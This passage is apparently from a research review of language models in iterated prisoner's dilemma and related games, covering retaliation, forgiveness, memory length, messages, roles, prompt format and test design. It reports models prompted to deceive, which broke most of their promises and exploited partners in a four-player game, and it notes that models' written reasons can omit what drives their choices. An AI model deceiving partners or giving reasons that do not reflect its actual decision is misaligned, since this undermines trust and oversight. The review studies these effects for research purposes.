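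The reminder seems to have changed which calculation Qwen made. It gave Qwen no new goal, because the prompt already included an instruction for the models to maximise their total score.

### What a reasoning model tracks about its partner

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined the internal representations of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, during play. The model played 50 games against each of five partners: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a random player. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt gave a 70 per cent chance of another round and showed only the ten most recent rounds.

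The researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions: what kind of partner it faced, and whether it would cooperate or defect. They read the probability of each answer from the model's output layer. The table shows the results before any reasoning and after all of it. It leaves out grim trigger, against which the best move depends on whether the model has already defected.

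| Partner | Identified correctly, before → after | Probability of defecting, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defect | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 29% → 65% |

With reasoning, the model defected more often against every partner in the table. Defection was the best reply to three of them, but it was a mistake against tit-for-tat, where the model would have played better by answering immediately. Some of this defection was not retaliation. In one game against the unconditional cooperator, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23.

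As rounds of mutual defection accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a partner that always defects, and the model's probability of defecting rose from 55 per cent in the first ten rounds to 73 per cent in the last ten. In 95 per cent of the rounds that it ended with the wrong answer about tit-for-tat, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning. The mistake wasn't always careless, because tit-for-tat and always defect look identical when the last ten rounds are all mutual defection, and only a cooperative move would reveal the difference. A model that doesn't make one can therefore keep defecting against a partner that would have cooperated.

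Within a single round, the model's view of its partner usually settled before its choice did. Changes in that view also predicted later changes in the choice better than changes in the choice predicted later changes in the view. This is consistent with the model assessing its partner and then choosing a move based on that assessment. But the order doesn't prove that the view causes the choice, since a model that habitually reviews the history first and chooses last would show much the same pattern.

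The researchers also used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a model's internal state makes it likely to produce. The lens found words such as "punish" and "retaliate" in many rounds in which the model never wrote them. These words were more common against random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger partners than against the two partners that never vary their moves. They don't show whether the model was planning to punish or expecting punishment.

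Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube removed sentences from the model's written reasoning and found that some removals altered its predictions for later sentences. They leave to future work the question of whether altering the model's internal state would make it cooperate again, so none of this shows that changing the model's view of its partner would change its play.

### Why do models retaliate?

The one-round calculation explains some defection, but it can't explain retaliation on its own, because a model relying only on that calculation would defect as readily after mutual cooperation as after a betrayal. Qwen3-8B's drop of 0.93 means that it cooperated at least 93 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation and at most 7 per cent after a betrayal. Short-sighted calculation better explains why Qwen3-8B failed to restart cooperation after it broke down. Jung and colleagues' reasoning models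 also cooperated 60 per cent of the time in one-round games with no information about the partner, even though the calculation is correct there, but the test set contained only ten such games.

Perhaps models retaliate because a defection changes their estimate of what the partner will do next. The DeepSeek results support this, and so does GPT-4's return to cooperation when Akata and colleagues told it that its partner sometimes makes mistakes. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) provide the main counterevidence in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. They trained simple classifiers to read estimates of the opponent from the internal states of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Pushing those states towards a particular estimate had only a weak effect on the models' moves. Acting optimally on the estimates would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95 per cent of games, so a model can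 have useful information about its partner and largely fail to act on it.

Models may also have learned from text how people are supposed to play. Both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash named tit-for-tat when explaining their retaliation, although their prompt described investments in green and blue projects. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) tested this influence by swapping the payoffs of "cooperate" and "defect". GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo still chose "cooperate" in every opening round, and both cited tit-for-tat in their reasoning. Both models usually followed the new payoffs when the prompt used neutral labels and didn't mention prisoners.

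Reasoning didn't always help models adjust to the swap. When Ong removed the game's name but kept the two familiar words, GPT-4o switched to the newly favourable move in 70 per cent of runs without reasoning and only 35 per cent with it. These were all opening moves, so they show that models recall a famous strategy but don't show that it produces their retaliation in later rounds.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found that replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" cut the three larger models' cooperation from 100 per cent to between 36 and 52 per cent. They could move Llama-3-8B's next choice from almost certain defection to almost certain cooperation by changing one component of its internal state. This establishes a cause of the choice in one small model, but the change affected the model's general leaning towards cooperation, not its response to a betrayal.

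Older models sometimes matched a partner's defection even when cooperating would always have earned them more. In a "harmony game" with these payoffs, run by De Melo and colleagues, they cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, and some of their explanations cited the partner's previous defections. The three newer models cooperated every time. This suggests that the older models retaliated partly because they tended to match the partner's moves, and that the newer ones were better at identifying when matching didn't apply.

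The evidence is mixed on the expectation that training for helpfulness should, if anything, make models more forgiving. Llama 3.1 8B's increased cooperation after betrayal fits that expectation, but other results don't. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models at three stages: before any training as assistants, after learning from example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma with the last forty rounds visible, average cooperation was about 54, 14 and 10 per cent at the three stages. The fall may be less dramatic than it looks, because 54 per cent is close to what random choices would produce, and the models without assistant training hardly responded to the payoffs. Still, these results give little support to the idea that assistant training generally makes models cooperative. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos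 likewise found that Llama-3-8B's internal push towards cooperation existed before its instruction training.

These explanations can all be partly true. A model might identify the game from its wording, apply the tit-for-tat strategy it learned in training, classify its partner as hostile, and then keep defecting because it calculates the payoffs for only one round. The evidence best supports the view that learned strategies and judgements about the partner together cause the first retaliation, and that short-sighted calculation helps prolong it in some small reasoning models.

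### Does the written reasoning cause the move?

Writing out reasoning can change a model's move. The DeepSeek experiment varied the amount of reasoning before the forced answer but kept the game and its history the same, so the added text must have caused the shift towards defection. Step-by-step prompts also ended cooperation in Llama-3-70B. Both results lend some support to Payne and Alloui-Cros's view that rationales are part of the decision.

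But the reasons a model gives may not be the ones behind its choice. The DeepSeek model's internal state pointed to "exploit" 605 tokens before the word appeared in its reasoning, and the model often left such ideas out of the text. In most of Sobotka and colleagues' tests, the models' internal estimates were more accurate than the ones they stated when asked. De Melo and colleagues also warn that the explanations in their study could be after-the-fact justifications.

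*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carry out the decision they state, but often fail to draw the correct conclusion from their own reasoning. A model that writes "I will defect" will therefore probably defect, but the reasoning before that statement may not explain why.

A model's written reason for a move is best treated as a hypothesis about why it made that move. To test it, a researcher could take a round in which the model concluded that its partner always defects and then retaliated, replace that conclusion with a sentence saying that the partner copies the model's last move, and let the model continue. If the model then cooperated, and irrelevant edits of the same length didn't make it cooperate, that would be good evidence that its stated view of the partner helped cause the retaliation.

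## Can memory, messages or instructions make a model more forgiving?

After cooperation breaks down, honest messages can make a model quicker to resume it. A short memory limits how long a model can retaliate for a defection, but also makes the model easier to exploit. Assigned roles mostly change how much a model cooperates with everyone, sometimes in the opposite direction from the one intended. The size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt also change how much models cooperate, but not in a consistent direction.

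A change to a model's memory, messages or instructions can raise its cooperation rate without making it more forgiving. The model has become more forgiving in a useful sense if it cooperates more with a partner who has returned to cooperation, but not with one who always defects. If it cooperates more with both, it has also become easier to exploit. Few experiments have tested a change against both kinds of partner.

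### How much of the past a model sees

In *The Memory Curse*, copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one. The researchers varied how many past rounds the prompt showed, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times. The payoffs were 300, 200, 100 and 0, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. The table shows the cooperation rates of seven open models, in per cent.

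| Model | Written reasoning | 0 rounds shown | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 47.4 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 12.3 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No | 87.0 | 96.8 | 85.4 | 58.9 | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 81.7 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 85.3 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Five others | Yes | 3–54 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
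| Five others | No | 94–100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The models that reasoned cooperated more when they had a little memory. With no history, a player can't reward or punish the other's earlier moves, and most of these models defected in at least half of the rounds. When shown a single past round, all seven cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time.

In the prisoner's dilemma, longer memory reduced cooperation in only two of the seven models, and it collapsed only in GPT-OSS-20B. The study's main finding is that cooperation declined in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, but most of those declines were in its three other games. Some were small, such as Mistral-7B's fall from 38 to 35 per cent in the Trust Game.

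The five models that were stable in the prisoner's dilemma, which *The Memory Curse* calls "immune", hardly ever had anything to forgive. Both players cooperated in practically every round, so a longer history only contained more cooperation. The researchers also found that some models kept cooperating even though up to about 90 per cent of their reasoning mentioned defection, and they interpret this as overriding the memory of betrayal. In games without a single defection, however, those mentions can only have been about what might happen.

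A long memory could prolong punishment. If a grim trigger player sees only the last *k* rounds, and its partner defects once and then always cooperates, the player defects for *k* rounds, until the partner's defection drops out of view, and then cooperates again. Forgetting doesn't help two such players facing each other, because each retaliation gives the other a new defection to punish. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time with two rounds in view, so it probably also forgave some defections that it could still see.

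The researchers' explanation is that models with long histories stop thinking about the future. They counted words in the models' reasoning and compared forward-looking language with language about past events and risk. When models could see 80 past rounds, the forward-looking share averaged 0.50 in the stable combinations and 0.34 in the others. As memory grew, words about betrayal and risk did not become much more common, but cooperative words became rarer, with a 57 per cent drop for GPT-OSS-20B. The change in wording could be a result of the breakdown in cooperation as well as its cause, since a model stuck in mutual defection has little reason to write about trust.

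### Can training or a cleaner record undo the damage?

To test their explanation, the researchers trained Mistral-7B further on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. When the model could see 80 past rounds, this training raised its cooperation rate from 85 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35 to 100 per cent in the Trust Game, although it included neither game. The researchers selected the examples for their reasoning rather than their final move, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned simply to cooperate rather than to reason about the future. It also played only copies of itself, so the experiment didn't test whether it would still punish a partner that always defects.

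Another test used the Trust Game, in which only one of the two players can gain by betraying a cooperator. The researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. The prompt was just as long as before, so the decline in cooperation came from the history's content. But this remedy hides betrayals from the model instead of leading it to forgive them, so it would work equally well for a partner that had defected in all 78 rounds.

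In the Trust Game, a copy of Llama-4-Scout that saw two past rounds played against a copy that saw 80. The copy with the shorter memory cooperated 28 percentage points more often than the other, and it kept trusting its partner even though the partner often didn't reciprocate.

Leaving out the written reasoning doesn't reliably keep cooperation high either. Without it, Mistral-7B kept cooperating fully in the prisoner's dilemma, but GPT-OSS-20B still fell to 25 per cent. In the Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B, when shown 80 rounds of history, cooperated 100 per cent of the time without reasoning and 7 per cent with it. Gemma-3-12B, when shown two rounds, cooperated only 6 per cent of the time without reasoning but 51 per cent with it. In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models cooperated at least 87 per cent of the time without reasoning even when they saw no history, so their high rates probably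 reflect a tendency to cooperate by default more than forgiveness.

A shorter memory can also make a model less forgiving, as it did with Llama 2 in Fontana and colleagues' games against an opponent that always defected.

A short summary of past games can lower players' earnings if its lessons are wrong for the next game. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four models played several short games, beginning with a three-round prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.1 then wrote strategic lessons from the records, and the researchers added these to the prompts for a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Players given the lessons earned 154 tokens on average, compared with 251 for players who had played the same early games but received only neutral advice. Many of the models given the lessons had concluded from the short games that betrayal was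 inevitable, and they applied this to a longer game in which cooperation could have earned them more.

### Messages between players

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested whether two copies of Gemma-3-12B could use messages to recover from accidental moves. The games had payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and lasted 30 rounds, although the prompt stated a 70 per cent chance of another round each time. A program reversed each intended move with a probability of 10 per cent, so on average at least one move was reversed in 19 per cent of rounds, or about six rounds per game. In half of the games, each player could send one sentence per round, which its partner read before the next move.

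The prompt warned that players sometimes act by mistake, but the history showed only the moves as carried out. A player who saw a defection had to guess whether the partner had meant it. If the partner intends to cooperate with probability *c*, the chance that a defection was an accident is

0.1c / (0.1c + 0.9(1 − c)).

The probability that a defection was accidental is 50 per cent if the partner intends to cooperate nine times out of ten, but only 10 per cent if the partner intends to cooperate half the time. Forgiveness therefore makes sense only if the player has some idea of the partner's intentions, which an honest message can provide.

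Each player also had a role. Neutral players cared only about their own payoff, benevolent players cared about their partner's as much as their own, and deceptive players could mislead their partner for gain. The probability that neutral players cooperated after mutual defection was 0.09 without messages (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14) and 0.22 with them (0.18 to 0.27).

If two neutral players decided independently at these rates, and ignoring accidental cooperation, it would take an average of about six rounds without messages, or two and a half with messages, for one of them to try cooperating again. In one game without messages, two neutral players both began defecting around round 20 and continued until the end. In a game with messages, both defected for two rounds, then one wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in the next round.

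The 0.22 figure is for rounds after mutual defection (DD), so it measures willingness to restart cooperation while the partner is still defecting, not return to cooperation. The strategies that best matched the neutral players' moves give some indirect evidence of broader forgiveness. They were harsh versions of tit-for-tat without messages, including one that punishes each defection twice, and more forgiving versions with messages.

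The warning about mistakes appeared in both versions of the prompt, so it can't explain the difference. A similar warning ended GPT-4's retaliation in Akata and colleagues' test, but even with the warning, Gemma players that sent no messages rarely restarted cooperation.

### Why the messages have to be honest

Benevolent players kept all their promises to cooperate, neutral players broke 1.1 per cent of theirs, and deceptive players broke 84 per cent. If half of all partners were deceptive and both kinds made the same number of promises, partners would keep only about 57 per cent of them. The wording gave little help in spotting the lies. A classifier that used the text to separate deceptive players' sincere promises from their false ones scored 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

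Even so, lying didn't improve a player's score in the two-player game. In the published payoffs, which seem to come from the games with messages, a deceptive player scored 1.69 points a round against a neutral one, while two neutral players scored 2.33 each. The neutral player scored 1.55 against the deceiver, only slightly less than the deceiver did. After a few broken promises, the neutral player could stop cooperating with that partner.

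That protection disappeared in a four-player game where players either harvested apples or cleaned up the pollution that threatened everyone's harvest. A deceptive player among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points a round without messages and 7.13 with them. Its false promises to clean encouraged the others to keep cleaning, and they couldn't exclude it from the harvest.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages only in four-player games. One-word messages raised cooperation from zero to 96.7 per cent in a Stag Hunt, in which hunters get the largest prize only if all four go after the stag. Nobody gains by deserting a group that is hunting the stag, so the increase reflects coordination rather than forgiveness. In their public goods game with punishment, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but cut the average payoff from 184 to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou write that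 players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

### Assigned roles

Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, gave three versions of GPT-3.5 a role before a six-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0. The roles were, for example, a diplomatic negotiator (cooperative) or a ruthless equities trader (competitive). The average cooperation rate was 67 per cent with altruistic roles, 62 with cooperative roles, 41 with selfish roles and 34 with competitive roles. It was 56 per cent in a control group with neutral descriptions, such as "a helpful assistant", or no description.

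The partners were an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and two tit-for-tat players, one that opened with cooperation and one that opened with defection. When given a cooperative role, GPT-3.5 had three to six times higher odds of cooperating with the tit-for-tat player that opened with cooperation than with the one that opened with defection. But it cooperated about as often with the unconditional defector as with the tit-for-tat player that opened with defection, although that player would have returned any cooperation, so the higher odds are weaker evidence of reciprocity than they appear.

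Over six rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates three times against a tit-for-tat player that opens with defection but only once against a constant defector, while grim trigger cooperates once against either. GPT-3.5 cooperated more often than grim trigger would, but like grim trigger, it did not detectably distinguish a hostile partner from one willing to reciprocate. The cooperative role raised its average cooperation without changing this.

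Altruistic roles had a stronger effect on the newest of the three versions, which cooperated at least 75 per cent of the time with every kind of partner. A player who cooperates that often with a constant defector earns at most 0.75 points a round, compared with 3 for defecting every time. In selfish roles, the two older versions cooperated more with cooperative partners, which also went against Phelps and Russell's prediction of minimal cooperation with any partner. Cooperating selectively like this is often sensible for a selfish player in a repeated game.

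### Payoff size and language

More recent models sometimes do the opposite of what their role suggests. Han and colleagues had five models play copies of themselves in 10,000 ten-round games. Each player's prompt included the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". They also multiplied all the payoffs by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Scaling the payoffs this way doesn't change which move earns more.

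The last two columns of the table show the cooperation rate with the cooperative role minus the rate with the selfish role, in percentage points. Payoffs count as small if every number in the payoff table is 1 or less.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across payoff sizes | Effect of role, small payoffs | Effect of role, larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | −22 | +21 |
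| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40–49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | −44 | −30 |

With small payoffs, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at every payoff size. Han and colleagues can't explain why. One possible explanation is that the prompt presents the game as a criminal interrogation, where "cooperative" could mean helping the police, but this wouldn't explain why the effect reverses in Claude and Gemini when the payoffs are larger.

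The effect of larger payoffs also differed between models. Grok mostly defected when the payoffs were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes, GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative, and Qwen became slightly less so. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, by Han and colleagues, reported that models become more cooperative as stakes grow, but the accepted version attributes the overall shift away from constant defection mainly to GPT and Grok. Most of the change occurred at or below the original payoff size, so the models may have been reacting to unfamiliar fractions rather than to the stakes.

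Han and colleagues also compared prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Within each model, the effect of payoff size was about twice as large in some languages as in others. No language made all the models most cooperative. The Arabic and Chinese prompts were flawed because they listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward, so differences between languages could come partly from this wording.

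Han and colleagues also compared each player's moves with four strategies. As payoffs grew, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok shifted from always defect towards always cooperate, meaning they cooperated more in general. Gemini shifted from always cooperate towards tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, which might suggest more reciprocity, although about 95 per cent of the tit-for-tat labels went to games that didn't exactly fit any of the four strategies. The list also omitted grim trigger, so we can't tell from the labels whether a model punished for one round or for good.

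Their measures of persistence and reciprocity are more informative about forgiveness. Persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five models. Persistence minus reciprocity equals the CD number minus the DC number, so each model was more likely to cooperate right after being betrayed than right after defecting on a cooperator. A player with this pattern often forgives a partner who has just exploited it, but once it has defected, it is slower to cooperate again with a partner who has already resumed cooperating. However, these figures combine all roles, languages and payoff sizes, and the same pattern would appear if some prompts made a model cooperate throughout and others made it defect throughout.

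## How much do the results depend on how the test is built?

Some results depend heavily on how the test is built. GPT-5.2 cooperated with a copy of itself in 98 per cent of rounds when the prompt described its role in a short paragraph, but in only 23 per cent when the description was a bulleted list. The same change had little effect on DeepSeek V3.2. Researchers can't tell in advance which results are this sensitive to the test's design, so they have to test for it.

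### One role in three formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested whether details that researchers rarely report can change how a model plays. Their game lasted ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and they ran each condition 30 times. They kept the game fixed and varied the format of the model's assigned role, the description of the game and the record of past rounds.

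The role was to maximise long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour and stay competitive. Its description was written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The figures below come from *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a fuller study by the same group. They cover games between copies of the same model. The first two columns show the change in cooperation from the paragraph version, in percentage points. The last two show the largest difference between any two versions. "ns" means not statistically significant.

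| Model | Role as a list | Role as a table | Game description | Record of past rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 (ns) | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 (ns) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | 9.0 (ns) | 13.8 (ns) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 (ns) |

The format can also reverse a conclusion about whether a model exploits a cooperative partner. Against a partner that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph. Defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so 2 is the largest difference possible. GPT-5.2 must therefore have defected in almost every round with the table and cooperated in almost every round with the paragraph.

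Yet with the same table, GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97 per cent of the time with its own copy. A player has no evidence about its partner in round one, so the prompts for the two kinds of game probably differed in some other way. One possible difference is the partner's name, which in the printed histories was "Opponent" for games against fixed strategies and "Other agent" for games between models.

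The list also had a much larger effect between copies. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the four fixed opponents and by 75 points against its copy. Two copies can magnify a small change because each reacts to the other. If a player cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperated and q after its partner defected, two copies of it cooperate at the long-run rate q / (1 − p + q) derived earlier. When q is 0.1, lowering p from 0.99 to 0.90 reduces the player's cooperation by 9 points with a partner that always cooperates, but from 91 to 50 per cent between two copies.

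The effects of the game descriptions are harder to interpret. One version presented cooperation as "safer" and defection as "riskier", which is wrong for this game, since a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator can get nothing. The baseline cooperation rates also differ between experiments. A moralised description, which contrasted cooperating fairly with exploiting the other person, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 percentage points, so the rate with the standard description can't have been above 80.7 per cent. The other experiment used the same paragraph role, but the rate there was 98.2 per cent. That difference of at least 17.5 percentage points is nearly as large as the effect of the moralised description, and it is unexplained. Either the prompts differed in some further detail or the results vary a lot between batches.

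Unreadable answers can also distort the results. If Ye and colleagues' program couldn't read an answer after one retry, it recorded a defection. Even a few such errors could matter when a model plays a copy of itself, because the copy would see a betrayal and might retaliate. The first release of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had to be corrected against the raw responses. The paper also warns that models with hidden reasoning may silently use up their token limit before answering. Counting those missing answers as defections could make the models that reason longest look the most selfish.

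Ye and colleagues propose auditing claims based on such games rather than dismissing the games as useless. Researchers would state a claim, decide in advance what would overturn it, vary the details of the test, and then limit the claim to the conditions in which it held. By this standard, the claim that copies of GPT-5.2 reliably cooperate fails, because their cooperation depends on the format of the role. The claim that GPT-4 refuses to cooperate again after one defection holds up better, because it remained true under most of the changes that Akata and colleagues made to their prompt.

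### Recognising a famous game

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may repeat what it learned about the game in training instead of working out what the payoffs imply. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this with 48 randomly generated games that used the labels Circle and Square. In the six games that were social dilemmas, the three larger models cooperated in 0 to 39 per cent of rounds, although they had always cooperated in the named prisoner's dilemma when they answered directly.

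Recognizing the game can also lower cooperation. Llama-3-8B cooperated 2 per cent of the time when given the game's name. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the name but kept the payoffs and the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", its average cooperation rate rose to 51 per cent, though the rate varied widely from run to run.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) raises the same problem for coordination games. It checks, among other things, whether a model can identify the type of game and predict how play will end. If a model can do both, we can't tell from its moves alone whether it worked them out or remembered them.

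Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, measure how far a language model's behaviour carries over between descriptions of the same task. They write many versions of a task with the same payoffs, fit a simple statistical model to the language model's choices in some versions, and use it to predict the choices in a new one. They then compare these predictions with those of a statistical model fitted directly to the new version. If the language model responds only to the payoffs, both should predict equally well. In seven one-shot economic tasks, the predictions carried over from other versions were often worse. Step-by-step reasoning helped on average but not in every case, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than the others.

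A model that recognises the game and retaliates because it has read about tit-for-tat is still retaliating, and many human participants in experiments have heard of the game too. But if a model's play depends on the game's name or labels, the result may not apply to a negotiation without them. A good way to check is to test the model with unfamiliar stories and new payoffs.

### Thirty runs of one model are not thirty people

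Repeated runs show how one model plays with one prompt. They give little evidence of how it would play with another prompt, and none of how much language models differ from one another. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that copies of Llama 4 varied less than people did, and tried two simple ways of making the copies more diverse. The spread of cooperation rates stayed similar when the copies had random temperatures, and three different personas produced consistent results.

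More runs don't solve the problem if they all use the same wording. Suppose a model's cooperation rate varies between equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and between runs of the same wording with a standard deviation of another 20. With k wordings and n runs of each, the standard error of the model's average rate is

√(20²/k + 20²/(kn)).

Running one wording 30 times gives a standard error of about 20 points. Spreading the same number of games across ten wordings, with three runs each, reduces it to about 7 points.

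Counting each run separately is reasonable if the claim is narrow. For example, a company that plans to use one model with one fixed prompt may need to know only how that combination behaves. But a claim about how people and language models differ requires data from many people and several models.

### Short games with a known end

Players who know which round is the last have a reason to defect other than retaliation. If a partner defects in round eight of ten and the model defects in rounds nine and ten, the model may be retaliating, or it may be defecting because the game is almost over.

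But a known end doesn't always cause defection. The prompt in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* stated that the game would last ten rounds, yet GPT-5.2 with the paragraph role defected in only 11 of its 600 choices against a copy of itself. It therefore cooperated in at least 49 of its 60 last-round choices. De Melo and colleagues ran 20-round games in which the same model defected in the last round against every generous partner. The two tests had different payoffs, partners and instructions, so a last-round result from one game can't safely be applied to another.

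Assigned personalities may also affect how agents play near the end of a game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that agents in a three-player public goods game behaved more alike towards the end, but those with cooperative personalities stayed varied for longer than those with selfish ones. Testing forgiveness well before the last round avoids most of these end-of-game effects, and running the same test with no fixed last round would show how much of them remains.

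### Does behaviour in games predict behaviour in real tasks?

There is little evidence on this question, and the best available study doesn't include a two-player prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open models in six group games. Teams of agents built from the same models then analysed data and wrote scientific reports under a shared budget. According to the paper, no earlier study had tested whether behaviour in games predicts performance in realistic joint work.

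Models that chose higher effort in one game, Weakest-Link, produced more accurate reports. Each of its ten players chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the group's lowest effort minus their own. If all ten choose 10, everyone earns 10, but if one chooses 0 instead, the other nine each lose 10. Kumar and colleagues found that the links between how models played the games and their reports remained after controlling for several other factors, so general ability doesn't seem to explain them fully.

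This is encouraging for games as a quick screening test, but it doesn't show that forgiveness carries over. A player in Weakest-Link gains nothing by undercutting a group that is already making full effort, so the game mainly tests coordination. The science tasks measured the accuracy, quality and completeness of the reports, not whether an agent would work again with a colleague who had let it down.

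Many real tasks also lack the basic conflict of a prisoner's dilemma. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies a setting in which the sender loses nothing by sharing information. A model that defects in a prisoner's dilemma for a higher score might share freely in this setting, and a model that cooperates in the dilemma might still fail to pass on useful information.

Researchers have the same doubts about games with human players. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) notes that economic games may not reflect real-world behaviour well and that small changes in design affect the results. For example, people give away less money in a game when they are also allowed to take some. This uncertainty about real-life behaviour is a good reason not to choose a model for negotiations based on its score in a points game.

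### Reading past an abstract

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, by Mukul Singh, Arjun Radhakrishna and Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft, shows why the details of a study need checking. In its tournament, language models played against 240 classical strategies, with 20 repeats of each pairing. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. But the comparison with people had only ten participants.

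Singh and colleagues write in their abstract that models adapt to a change in the opponent's strategy within a few rounds, "rivaling or surpassing human adaptability". But in the introduction, they list among their main findings that the models adapted more slowly than people. The results table supports the abstract, with an average of 3.7 rounds for the AI and 5.4 for people. The introduction also includes a difference of 24.5 rounds, far larger than anything in the table.

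The other human results have similar problems:

- Singh and colleagues conclude that people cooperated more than the AI after the change of strategy. In their table, people cooperated 62.3 per cent of the time and the AI 66.8 per cent.
- The table lists how quickly players recovered after a switch even for opponents that never switched.
- Against those opponents, the AI supposedly cooperated 81.4 per cent of the time and averaged 4.25 points a round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player with that cooperation rate can average at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37 points.

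Singh and colleagues also don't name the models they tested, and they state in a checklist at the end of the paper that they used no human subjects. The tournament results could still be sound, but the human comparison can't support a claim in either direction. Someone who read only the abstract on Microsoft's web page for the study would not notice any of this.

### A fair test of forgiveness

A better test would begin with five rounds in which the partner cooperates, so that there is some cooperation to restore. The model would then play against four kinds of scripted partner:

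- **No betrayal:** the partner cooperates in rounds six to eight as well.
- **Accident:** the partner chooses to cooperate in round six, but the computer reverses the move and the record shows this. The partner cooperates in rounds seven and eight.
- **Planned betrayal:** the partner makes the same moves as in the accident version, but the record shows that it chose to defect.
- **Persistent betrayal:** the partner defects on purpose from round six to the end.

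The accident and the planned betrayal would differ only in the explanation for the defection, so any difference in the model's response would show how much the partner's intention matters. From round nine, every partner except the persistent defector would play tit-for-tat. Continued defection would then lower the model's payoff, unlike in GPT-4's game against the defect-once player, where a grudge and exploitation looked the same. Researchers could move the betrayal by a round or two between games to make it less predictable.

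The player's move in round seven measures immediate forgiveness, and its moves in rounds eight and nine measure return to cooperation. Players make these choices before they see any response from tit-for-tat, so they all face the same sequence of moves. The table shows the cooperation rates that five textbook strategies would produce.

| Strategy | Round 7, after a betrayal | Rounds 8–9, partner cooperates again | Rounds 8–9, partner keeps defecting | Rounds 7–9, no betrayal |
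|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Always defect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each strategy has a different pattern, so the test can distinguish a player who holds a grudge from one who exploits everybody, and useful forgiveness from a willingness to be exploited. Some players will defect before round six, and researchers should report those games separately instead of dropping them.

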